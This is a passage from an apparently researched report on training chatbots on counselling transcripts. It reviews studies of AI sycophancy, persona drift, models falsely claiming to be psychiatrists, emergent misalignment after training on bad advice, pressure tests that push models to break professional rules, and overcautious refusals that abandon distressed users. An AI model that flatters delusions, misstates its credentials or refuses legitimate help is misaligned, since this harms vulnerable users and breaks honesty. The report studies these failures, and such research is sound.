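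This argument is based on how training works, and the size of the effect is unknown. A developer could reduce the effect by giving the model a client's earlier sessions as context, but few datasets link sessions from the same client, and one that does, PsychEval, is synthetic.

Even a model that had learned when to wait would often be wrong to do so. A therapist expects to see the client again next week, but a chatbot user may ask one question and act on the answer that night. A therapist would also be unlikely to wait if the client planned to post the texts that evening, because patience makes more sense with an old belief than with a plan the client cannot undo.

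A chatbot can also interfere with therapy when the therapist does challenge the client. In WBUR's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings*, the clinical social worker Dan Sutelman says that some adult clients have asked a chatbot about observations he made in therapy, and that the chatbot tends to validate the client and undermine the therapy. This is one clinician's impression, but it shows how a supportive reply can do harm when a client needs to consider something uncomfortable.

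### Warmth training and mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether a warmer style changes what a model says in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations with people, with instructions to make the replies warmer but keep the meaning and facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

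The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions that have checkable answers. The warm models' error rates were higher in every area, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so this was a relative increase of about 60%. These averages are lower than the increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

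The gap grew to 11.9 points when the researchers added a statement of sadness to the question, and shrank to 5.24 points when they added an expression of deference to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The warm models were therefore least reliable, compared with the originals, when users expressed sadness, which is when people are especially likely to want a warm reply.

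To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked each question with and without a wrong suggestion, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A model that gets both versions wrong may not know the answer, but one that is wrong only when the user suggests London has changed its answer to match the user's belief. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals' when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion.

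In human writing, warm language often accompanies white lies, softened truths and a reluctance to contradict, so training a model to use warm language may make these habits more likely too. This is a more likely explanation than the models learning wrong answers from the training data, because GPT-4o had instructions to preserve the facts in its rewrites and the researchers checked a sample of them.

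A control experiment supports this. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' additional errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but length does not explain the errors either, because the average increase was still 6.99 points after adjusting for it.

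Ordinary tests could easily miss the problem, because four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on a broad knowledge test, and all five did on a mathematics test. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, also tended to reduce accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

### What this implies for counselling data

The models in the experiment were trained on everyday chatbot answers written in a friendlier style, including factual and technical answers. None was trained on therapy transcripts, so applying the result to counselling data is an inference, and there are reasons both to believe and to doubt it.

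Counselling replies contain a lot of empathy and validating language, which the rewriting in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment also added. They suspect that the experiment understates the risk for companion and counselling apps, because developers of those apps may train on more intimate and emotional conversations.

A therapist's warmth, however, differs from the warmth in the experiment. Under the rewriting instructions, which Cheung and Yang (2026) reproduce in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend". A close friend often takes sides, which a therapist has professional reasons not to do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest replies from skilled therapists as a possible remedy, since these could show a model how to disagree warmly.

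Transcripts could therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on how often and how well the helpers in them disagree with clients. Supportive text is not enough to prevent it, since a version of Therabot trained on peer-support forums reinforced users' unhealthy thoughts. The available datasets also contain little skilled disagreement. A direct test would be to train a model on real therapy sessions and then ask it the same questions with and without expressions of sadness and false beliefs.

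### Whether empathetic models refuse less

Agreeing with a false belief is different from helping with a harmful request, but both can come from a reluctance to say no. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four small models on 1,431 examples from each of several datasets, then tested the models on 300 harmful requests. The datasets included ESConv, the peer-support chats; EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of short conversations about emotional experiences; and one from the PersonaFuse project, in which users were low in agreeableness (sceptical, blunt and hard to persuade).

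The table shows how often each model appeared to comply, so lower is better.

| Training data | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% |
| ESConv | 55% | 44% | 41% | 85% |
| Disagreeable users | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% |

EmpatheticDialogues made three of the four models much more compliant. ESConv's effect varied by model, with changes of about +15 points for Qwen, +4 for SmolLM3, −10 for Llama and −15 for Mistral. These results show that a developer cannot assume a dataset is harmless just because everyone in it is kind, but they do not support a general rule that peer-support chats make a model less safe.

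Llama's results are weak evidence about how this training affects existing safeguards, because Llama complied with 94% of the requests before the training and had almost no safeguards to lose. Almost any training that changed how it answered could have lowered that figure.

The scoring is also crude. A program counted a reply as compliant if it contained none of about 30 stock refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It would count a polite refusal that used different wording as compliance. It could also count "I'm sorry you're going through this" as a refusal even if the model then complied fully. This second error matters particularly for empathetic models, which are likely to say "I'm sorry" more often than most.

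Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their training data may explain part of the difference. They deliberately made about a sixth of it conversations in which ChatGPT had refused a request. Datasets like ESConv, in which people comfort each other about problems such as breakups, seldom contain harmful requests, so they give a model little practice at refusing.

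But this cannot be the whole explanation. When Cheung and Yang applied the same warm rewriting as Ibrahim and colleagues to the same source of ChatGPT conversations, compliance rose in two models (from 38% to 52% and from 40% to 49%) and fell in the other two. Their learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was 20 times higher than the one Ibrahim and colleagues used for their open models. This heavier training could have erased more of the models' earlier safety training. The two teams also used different models, requests and scoring methods, so their results may not conflict.

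### Pairing difficult users with calm replies

Cheung and Yang argue that refusals weaken because of the conversations used in training, not because of empathy itself. In most empathetic conversations, the person being comforted asks for nothing objectionable, so the training data pairs warmth with compliance and rarely includes a warm reply that sets a limit. As a remedy, they have GPT-4o rewrite the user's messages to be blunt and sceptical, then rewrite the replies to be warm and calm without giving in.

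The researchers tested the two parts of the remedy on ChatGPT conversations. Rewriting only the users' messages reduced compliance in all four models, but two became less warm than before training and the other two gained little warmth. Rewriting the replies as well made all four models warmer than before training. They also complied less often than after ordinary warmth training, although SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before training.

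The researchers then used 1,000 examples from MentalChat16K, which combines reconstructed coaching sessions with synthetic exchanges. Of the data in their experiments, this is the closest to counselling transcripts.

| Version of MentalChat16K | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51% | 59% | 39% | 95% |
| Warm replies | 74% | 61% | 25% | 61% |
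| Blunt users, warm and calm replies | 66% | 53% | 8% | 34% |

The remedy did better than plain warmth on every model, but Qwen still complied more often than before training. Small differences in the table are hard to interpret because the same Qwen model, before training, had a rate of 40% in the first experiment and 51% in this one.

Cheung and Yang attribute the improvement to data design alone, without safety labels. GPT-4o's own safety training may also have contributed, because the instructions for rewriting the replies required it to refuse harmful requests when necessary and to avoid sycophantic agreement with unsafe or manipulative users.

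Some apparent refusals may also reflect a loss of ability. In one five-message conversation about computer security, the remedied model began every reply with nearly the same sentence, whatever the user had asked. Its final reply contained nothing harmful, but the model may have been repeating itself rather than refusing. The experiments also did not test whether the remedy makes the model agree less with false beliefs, so they do not show that it solves the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found.

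The idea still applies to counselling data. Sessions in which a skilled helper stays kind to a difficult client without giving way may be more valuable for training than their small number suggests. They would show a model how to say no to the woman's plan without dismissing her hurt.

### Agreement in everyday advice

General-purpose assistants already agree too much, even without training on counselling sessions. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

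Sycophancy appears to be less common in actual use, at least for one company's models. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Another Claude model classified 9% of these conversations as sycophantic, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. In a typical failure, Claude agreed that a partner or relative was at fault after hearing only the user's side, as a model might with the woman and her sister.

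Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. To train Claude against this, Anthropic wrote synthetic relationship problems that imitated the ways users push back. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing relationship conversations that had already gone wrong. Anthropic does not attribute the improvement to this training specifically, because much else had changed between the two models.

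More recent models still give way when users persist. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. Another model played a user who wrote five messages and adapted to the replies. Grok 4.6 failed least often, in 26% of the conversations, and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often, in 64%. The researchers favoured scenarios in which another model had already failed, so these figures don't estimate how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

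About 94% of the failures came after the first reply. In the most common failure, the model abandoned a well-supported position when the user insisted without offering new evidence. A test based on single replies would miss most of these failures, as would training examples that end after one exchange. *TD-DPO* (2026), which uses preference training to reduce sycophancy in conversations about autism intervention, also summarises earlier findings that sycophancy builds up over several turns.

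Pulipaka and colleagues next told the models to put accuracy first. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell from 64% to 7%, but in 110 separate conversations designed to test validation, its failures rose from 5.5% to 42%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell from 27% to 3%, while its validation failures rose from 1% to 15.5%. The models had become more accurate partly by ignoring what users said about their feelings. A chatbot that does this could be nearly as unhelpful to someone in distress as one that flatters them.

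A more careful instruction avoided most of the damage. It told the models to hold their position under pressure and to acknowledge what the user had disclosed. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 25% and GPT-6 Astra's to 8%, with no increase in validation failures. The researchers had tuned this instruction against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. But it shows that current models can be warm and firm in the same conversation without training on transcripts.

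### Delusions and long conversations

Sycophancy is most dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. They found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots showed signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

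These figures come from severe cases that people chose to report, so they can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among chatbot users. The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots are just as flattering in ordinary long conversations, the 80% figure would not explain why these 19 people were harmed.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, describes how validation can turn into endorsement. Some users told a chatbot that they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing, and it kept affirming their interpretation when it could have suggested an ordinary explanation. According to relatives who read the conversations, users took even routine supportive language as confirmation. Someone who believes that strangers are following them may hear "That must be terrifying" as agreement that they are being followed.

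*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a chatbot's agreement can lead even an ideal reasoner into a false belief. To illustrate the basic mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his colleagues are plotting against him. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if the plot is real, so he should double the odds each time it agrees. After five agreements, the odds are 32 to 9, or about 78%.

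If the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement isn't evidence, and his estimate should have stayed at 10%. He did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot's agreement depended on whether the claim was true. A therapist who accepts a claim for now could mislead a client in the same way, but can notice the client becoming more certain and change course.

Emotional conversations may also change how a model behaves more generally. Developers train an assistant to be helpful and level-headed, but the model can still play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant character in the internal activity of three open models. They recorded each model's activity while it answered as itself and while it played hundreds of roles, from consultant to ghost. They then subtracted the average activity across the roles from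 the model's usual activity. This gave them a direction they could use to measure how close a model was to its usual character.

The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages in which a user disclosed something painful were among the most likely to cause drift.

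Drift does not always cause harm, but some of the resulting conversations were alarming. When a simulated user withdrew from other people, Qwen 3 32B generated replies supporting the withdrawal and promising to be with the user forever. Its reply to another user, whose family was worried about their beliefs, included the sentence "You're not losing touch with reality." These are individual cases with simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time. Newer models may be more stable.

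The researchers could limit the drift by correcting the model's activity as it wrote:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activity at one layer, ⟨h, v⟩ is its position along the direction v, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. If the position is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. When the researchers replayed the conversations with this correction, Qwen still offered emotional support, but it encouraged the isolated user to connect with other people and no longer reinforced the other user's beliefs.

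It is unclear whether training on therapy transcripts would increase this drift or reduce it. The transcripts are full of the painful disclosures that trigger it. But Lu and colleagues took two models that had only been pretrained and pushed them towards the assistant's end of the scale, and the models then more often described themselves as having supportive and professional jobs, including therapist. A therapist's steadiness may therefore be close to the character that developers want an assistant to keep. If so, sessions in which the helper stays steady with a distressed client could reduce the drift, while sessions in which the helper goes along with everything the client says could increase it.

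## Clinical advice the model is not qualified to give

A chatbot can leave a user's mistake uncorrected by agreeing too much, and it can introduce its own mistake by diagnosing a disorder or changing a treatment. Therapy transcripts contain many sentences in which licensed helpers properly diagnose disorders or change treatments, but the same sentences can be wrong when a model repeats them to someone else.

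### A diagnosis without the assessment

In an invented session, a client tells a psychiatrist, "I'm sleeping three hours a night and I feel fantastic. I've just signed a lease on a shop." The psychiatrist answers, "I think this is bipolar disorder. Stop the sertraline tonight, and I'll see you on Thursday." Antidepressants such as sertraline can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder.

The transcript leaves out most of what the psychiatrist based this reply on. At an earlier appointment, the psychiatrist had asked about past episodes and learned that the client's brother has the disorder. A blood test had ruled out an overactive thyroid, which can cause similar symptoms. The psychiatrist also prescribed the sertraline, holds a licence that a medical board can take away, and will see on Thursday whether the advice was right.

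Suppose 100 clients in the training data describe little sleep and high spirits, and psychiatrists correctly diagnose bipolar disorder in 60 of them. A model given only those words learns to name the disorder about 60% of the time. But people usually see a psychiatrist because someone already suspects an illness. If only 10 in every 100 chatbot users who write the same words have the disorder, the model will still tell about 60 of them that they have it, and only about 6 of those will actually have it. The other 54 or so will get a wrong diagnosis, even though every diagnosis in the training data was correct.

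The instruction about sertraline could do more damage than the diagnosis. Someone who isn't manic might stop a drug that was working, and stopping suddenly can itself cause symptoms. "I'll see you on Thursday" is also a false promise when it comes from a model. Tahir's CBT-trained models made similar ones when they offered to phone clients.

In *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o exceeded the standard for the US counsellors' licensing exam, so a lack of textbook knowledge is not the main problem. In *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, Nguyen, Taher and colleagues found that models did well on questions about intake, assessment and diagnosis but worse on professional practice and ethics. A model may be able to state that a doctor should check the thyroid first and still skip that step, because the helpers in its training data had already done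 it.

### Coaches, peers and strangers who give treatment advice

Some helpers give clinical advice they aren't qualified to give. For example, a coach might tell a client, "That's classic ADHD. Cut out sugar before you let anyone put you on pills." The training loss is calculated the same way for this advice as for a psychiatrist's, because it doesn't depend on who is speaking.

Peer counsellors have limited training. Volunteers on the platform that Iftikhar and colleagues used to compare human and model sessions complete 25 to 40 hours, while forum users need no training at all. Someone who posts "I came off mine in a week and was fine" about a medication may be describing their own experience accurately, but following their example could be dangerous for a reader.

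Mixing coaching with therapy data creates another problem because a good reply from one kind of helper can be a bad one from the other. A coach who hears about a client's plan to open a shop might ask, "What would make the opening a success?" That question suits most coaching clients, but it would encourage someone who is manic to pursue the plan. A model trained on both kinds of session without labels cannot reliably imitate the right helper for the situation. It may combine a coach's enthusiasm for plans with a therapist's readiness to name disorders.

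A developer could reduce the confusion by stating the helper's role at the start of each training example, then giving the chatbot a single role when it is deployed. But the labels would have to describe what the helpers did, because job titles alone would mislabel the coaches in MentalChat16K.

Lyra Health, a company that provides mental health care to employees and their families, kept the two apart when it launched its own AI by offering it first to coaching clients. Lyra's *Building the Blueprint for AI-Enhanced Care* (2026) explains that coaching clients actively practise skills for the most common kinds of stress, and that they do better when they keep practising between sessions. The AI can help them practise at any hour, and the human coach discusses their AI conversations with them in the next session. Starting with coaching also let Lyra use the screening and safety checks it already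 had.

These reasons are sensible, but they come from a company promoting its product, and the article gives no results. The screening probably matters more than calling the product "coaching", because without it many people who need a clinician would still use the chatbot, just as they go to life coaches.

### What clinicians flag in chatbots' answers

General-purpose models give clinical advice too. In *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 100 mental health professionals rated answers to 100 questions that people had posted on CounselChat. Each question had four answers, three from different models and one from a therapist on the site. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source. They flagged an answer for medical advice if it contained therapeutic or diagnostic guidance that only a licensed professional should give.

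| Source of the answers | Overall quality, out of 5 | Ratings that flagged medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists on CounselChat | 2.60 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29 | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 7% |

The therapists received the most flags, although CounselChat verifies them. Even a licensed therapist can't assess a stranger from one anonymous post, so these therapists were in much the same position as a chatbot. Developers use CounselChat answers as training data, and a model that closely imitated them might give clinical advice it isn't qualified to give more often than GPT-4 or Gemini did.

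The flagged advice varied widely in seriousness. GPT-4 sometimes recommended specific medications, such as the class of antidepressants that includes sertraline. All three models suggested techniques such as mindfulness. The raters thought these techniques needed tailoring and oversight, though a self-help book might recommend them too. Raters who spent the longest on the task flagged more sentences, so the percentages partly reflect how closely the raters read.

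Ten of the professionals then wrote 120 questions meant to provoke six kinds of failure, with 20 questions for each. Five others judged the answers of nine models. GPT-5 gave advice about specific medication in 47% of its answers to the questions designed to elicit it, compared with 10% or less for each of the other models. It also had the highest rates of suggesting a specific therapy technique (85% of answers) and speculating about symptoms (60%). Yet it was among the least judgmental models and made the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user. A newer model can evidently get better at listening while also giving more clinical advice. All nine were general-purpose models, so transcripts are not the only source of the problem.

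Models may not be reliable enough to find such advice and remove it before training. When Li and colleagues tested eight models as judges of the 120-question set, the best scored 0.50 on F1, which reaches 1 only when a judge catches every failure and raises no false alarms.

### Breaches of professional ethics

Giving clinical advice is one of several ways a chatbot can break the rules that bind human helpers. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months comparing chatbots' behaviour with professional codes, including that of the American Psychological Association. Seven trained peer counsellors wrote CBT instructions for versions of GPT, Llama and Claude and tried them on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, the recreated conversations from the team's earlier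 comparison.

The researchers sorted the violations into 15 kinds, two of which concern scope of practice. In some sessions, the chatbot failed to identify a problem as beyond its competence and carried on. In others, it identified the limit but abandoned the client. When one client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed, the chatbot replied that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and advised talking to a professional or a trusted person. A psychologist called this "absolutely unethical" because the client had been describing rejection and the reply was another rejection. The psychologist wanted the chatbot to explain its limits with compassion and give a crisis number (the section "Disclosures of suicide risk and other emergencies" covers such protocols).

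Brown University's announcement *New study* (2025) says that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The research catalogues these violations but does not measure how often they occur. The chatbots were also only given instructions, not trained on transcripts.

Two other studies include models with counselling training. *PsychEthicsBench* (Shen, Fong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 2,612 open-ended questions based on Australian professional guidelines. Four of the five models specialised for mental health gave fewer ethical answers than the general-purpose models they were built on. The worst, SQPsychLLM, was trained on the synthetic sessions of Vu and colleagues. It answered ethically 10% of the time, compared with 60% for Llama 3 8B, the model it was built on. Over half of its answers failed a basic quality check, but even among those that passed, only 20% were ethical.

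SQPsychLLM also misstated its credentials in more than 38% of its answers. An example of such a claim is "As a psychiatrist in Australia". Shen and colleagues think this probably happens because the model was trained only on dialogues between therapists and clients, in which the helper never has reason to mention being an AI. That is plausible, since models imitate their training data, but it can't be the only cause, because Llama 2 13B made such claims about as often without any counselling training.

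Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Support Crosses the Line*, tested nine models in Chinese. A simulated user tried different kinds of pressure, such as urgency or flattering trust, to find what would make each model break a professional rule within 15 replies. ChatCounselor, the model trained on Psych8k's reconstructed sessions, broke a rule in 94% of 1,058 scenarios, and in 67% it did so in its first reply. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 31% and 7%.

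ChatCounselor is a small model from 2023, so its age and size could explain much of this gap. The researchers conclude that counselling models did worse than general-purpose open models, but SoulChat, the other counselling model, failed in 78% of scenarios, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B failed in 81%. Rules on competence, scope and referral were among those the open models broke least often. The study gives good reason to doubt that counselling training protects a model under pressure, but only weak evidence that it makes a model worse.

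### Training on wrong advice

Clinical advice from an unqualified source is often wrong, and training a model on wrong advice can change its behaviour on topics unrelated to health. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether training a model on wrong advice in one field makes it misaligned in others. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and gave the copies 44 prompts on a range of subjects. A copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtly wrong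 answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when checking transcripts.

The researchers think this happens because a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious or sarcastic ones who give bad advice. Making these characters more active helps the model predict the wrong answers, but it also brings out their other habits. The researchers found a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies behave better.

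When the researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, the model began to misbehave once 25% of the answers were wrong. The toxic pattern was already more active at 5%, although the model still passed the behavioural tests at that level.

Estimates of the effect vary. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved in 26.8% of 1,344 answers to questions outside medicine. But Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that such rates depend heavily on the questions, the model judge and the cut-off scores. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports apparent misbehaviour at rates of 4.5% and 5.9% after training on unusual but harmless preferences. A rate of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence that a dataset contains bad advice, while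 a rate near 27% is harder to attribute to harmless training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites the finding that harmless versions of bad-advice datasets do not cause comparable misbehaviour.

Stopping training early usually prevents the wider misbehaviour, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), but in models trained on bad medical advice the misbehaviour emerged early, and the researchers could not separate it from learning the task. Diluting the bad data may also help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was ordinary chat, and five of six models showed almost no wider misbehaviour, including both models trained on bad medical advice.

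But dilution may only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work in which diluted models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts resembling their training data. A counselling chatbot's users will send such prompts. Further training on good data is more promising. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made GPT-4o misbehave by training it on insecure code, then cut its misbehaviour to 0.5% by briefly training it on correct health advice.

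The experiments with these datasets used answers that were wrong for anyone who asked, whereas advice in a counselling transcript can be right for the client, as the psychiatrist's diagnosis was. Nobody seems to have tested whether training a model on correct advice without the assessment behind it has the same effect as training it on bad advice. Unfiltered forum posts are a clearer concern, since some of their advice is wrong for everyone. A developer who uses them has good reason to check the advice before training and to test the finished model on realistic messages from people in distress, as well as on general questions.

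### The law on AI therapy

Some US states have begun to restrict what chatbots may offer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to provide or advertise therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The bill became law on 1 August 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025). Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

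Licensed therapists in Illinois may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions, detect clients' emotions, issue treatment plans without the therapist's review, or communicate with clients therapeutically. The Act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot could hardly qualify as peer support, which the Act defines as help from individuals with lived experience of mental illness or recovery. Coaching has no exemption. The Act covers services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioural health, so whether it applies to a coaching chatbot may depend on how regulators interpret "improve". The makers of a general-purpose assistant could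 argue that it is closer to self-help material. These provisions do not restrict what a developer may use as training data, which is mainly governed by the privacy rules discussed in "Privacy and consent of the people in the transcripts".

Researchers who addressed an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, disagreed about what should happen next. In *Evaluating Use of Large Language Models for Therapy*, Agnew and Ong showed chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists. They urged regulators to stop companies from hosting or advertising general-purpose models in that role, and to consider treating models that provide mental health information as medical devices. They also pointed to California's SB 243, which requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for responding to suicide and report statistics on its use. They called for research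 into the effects of new rules in Nevada, Illinois and California.

Jacobson, who leads the Therabot project, told the committee that bans like the one in Illinois suppress clinical research and leave unregulated companion chatbots untouched. He also opposed requiring prescriptions for therapy chatbots, because clinicians are already too scarce. He argued that the FDA should review the organisation that makes a chatbot rather than each version, because models change so quickly. He would approve purpose-built chatbots with expert-reviewed training data, human oversight and monitoring after release. Therabot fits that description closely, so he has an interest in the outcome, but his point about companion chatbots doesn't depend on that interest.

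A ban also doesn't give an injured user the recourse that a human therapist's client would have. The penalties in Illinois go to the state. In a statement quoted by IFLScience, Zainab Iftikhar said that human therapists who commit malpractice are subject to governing boards and liability rules, but that no established regulatory framework exists for chatbots.

### What people lose when a chatbot refuses

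According to Jacobson's slides, three in five people with a mental disorder do not receive even minimally adequate care. The simplest way to keep a model within its scope would be to remove all clinical content from the transcripts and train it to refuse clinical questions, but this would leave many of these people with no information.

Professionals also dislike refusals. In CounselBench, GPT-4 declined to answer about a third of the time and recommended a professional instead. GPT-4 received half as many flags for medical advice as Llama 3.3, but its overall rating was a point lower. The most common complaint about its low-rated answers, at 49%, was that the feedback was unconstructive. Shen and colleagues found that a model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how ethically it behaved, and warned that a refusal without empathy or an alternative can discourage people from seeking help.

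A chatbot can often give a user information, such as why a symptom is urgent, and leave the diagnosis and treatment to someone who can examine them. If the user who wrote the message about the shop were taking sertraline, the chatbot could reply, "Sleeping so little while feeling this good can be a sign of mania, and antidepressants sometimes trigger it. There are other possible causes. Please call whoever prescribed the sertraline today, and ask before you change the dose."

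Some clinicians would still object, since CounselBench counts speculating about symptoms as a failure. An anxious user might also take the mention of mania as a diagnosis. But if the suspicion is wrong, the user loses little more than the time for a phone call, whereas a flat refusal could leave a manic episode untreated. Recordings of treatment are unlikely to contain many replies like this one, because a psychiatrist who can make the diagnosis doesn't need to refer the client elsewhere.

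## Disclosures of suicide risk and other emergencies

A crisis disclosure is a direct or indirect statement that someone may be in danger, for example from suicide, abuse or psychosis. "I've been thinking about suicide" is direct. An invented example of an indirect disclosure is a man writing to a chatbot, "My neighbour has agreed to take the dog. It's a relief to have everything sorted out." He may be moving abroad or preparing to end his life, and a trained helper would ask him which. Transcripts could in principle teach a model to ask too, but most collections contain few emergencies and omit much of what helpers do about them.

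### Why transcripts contain few emergencies

The frequency of emergencies depends on where the conversations come from. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 sessions with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health, and found possible suicide risk or self-injury in about 2.7% of them. Volunteers on Sahar's crisis line marked 17% of chats for suicide risk. The rate in ordinary therapy is probably between ChatGPT's and Sahar's, so therapy transcripts would still give a developer far more examples of everyday worry than of danger.

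Researchers also screen out people at risk. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) checked the realism of its simulated clients against 50 voice conversations between real users and a chatbot called Amanda. None of the 50 involved risk, because the original studies had not let users who presented with risk continue. This protected those users, but it meant the researchers could check the realism only of simulated clients without risk. Synthetic training data can have the same gap. CACTUS, for example, covers only mild depression and anxiety.

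Organisations that have records of conversations about emergencies often keep them private. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* describes models that detect risk well in text-based crisis counselling, but its data statement says that, for privacy and ethical reasons, the chats cannot be published.

The decisive steps in an emergency often happen outside the conversation. Vowels and colleagues list what therapists and services can do once they identify a risk, including starting emergency procedures, arranging a handover and following up. A general-purpose chatbot usually can't confirm who or where a user is, contact a local service or find out whether help arrived.

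Talkspace's researchers found examples of clients disclosing suicide risk by looking for therapists' written attempts to prevent suicide. Transcripts from text-based therapy can therefore show a model how therapists ask about danger, even though they omit the phone call that follows.

### Recognising an indirect disclosure

Clinicians resolve ambiguity by asking questions. A professional interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) described asking whether a client has a plan, intends to act on it and has attempted suicide before, and becoming more concerned with each yes. The scoring guide in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* calls for at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when a user may be at risk. A chatbot should ask the man giving away his dog that question first, because a crisis number alone would make little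 sense if he is emigrating.

Safeguards that depend on particular words can miss indirect disclosures. In June 2025, Hepburn, in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, gave several chatbots an indirect statement from a sample Therabot conversation. ChatGPT and Claude offered crisis resources and asked a follow-up question. Gemini and Copilot offered resources but did not invite further conversation. The safeguard on Character.AI, a companion app, did not activate, apparently because the statement contained none of its trigger words. This was one informal trial, and the products have changed since.

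Some disclosures make sense only in light of earlier messages. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's separate risk detector did not respond, but the conversational model recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources.

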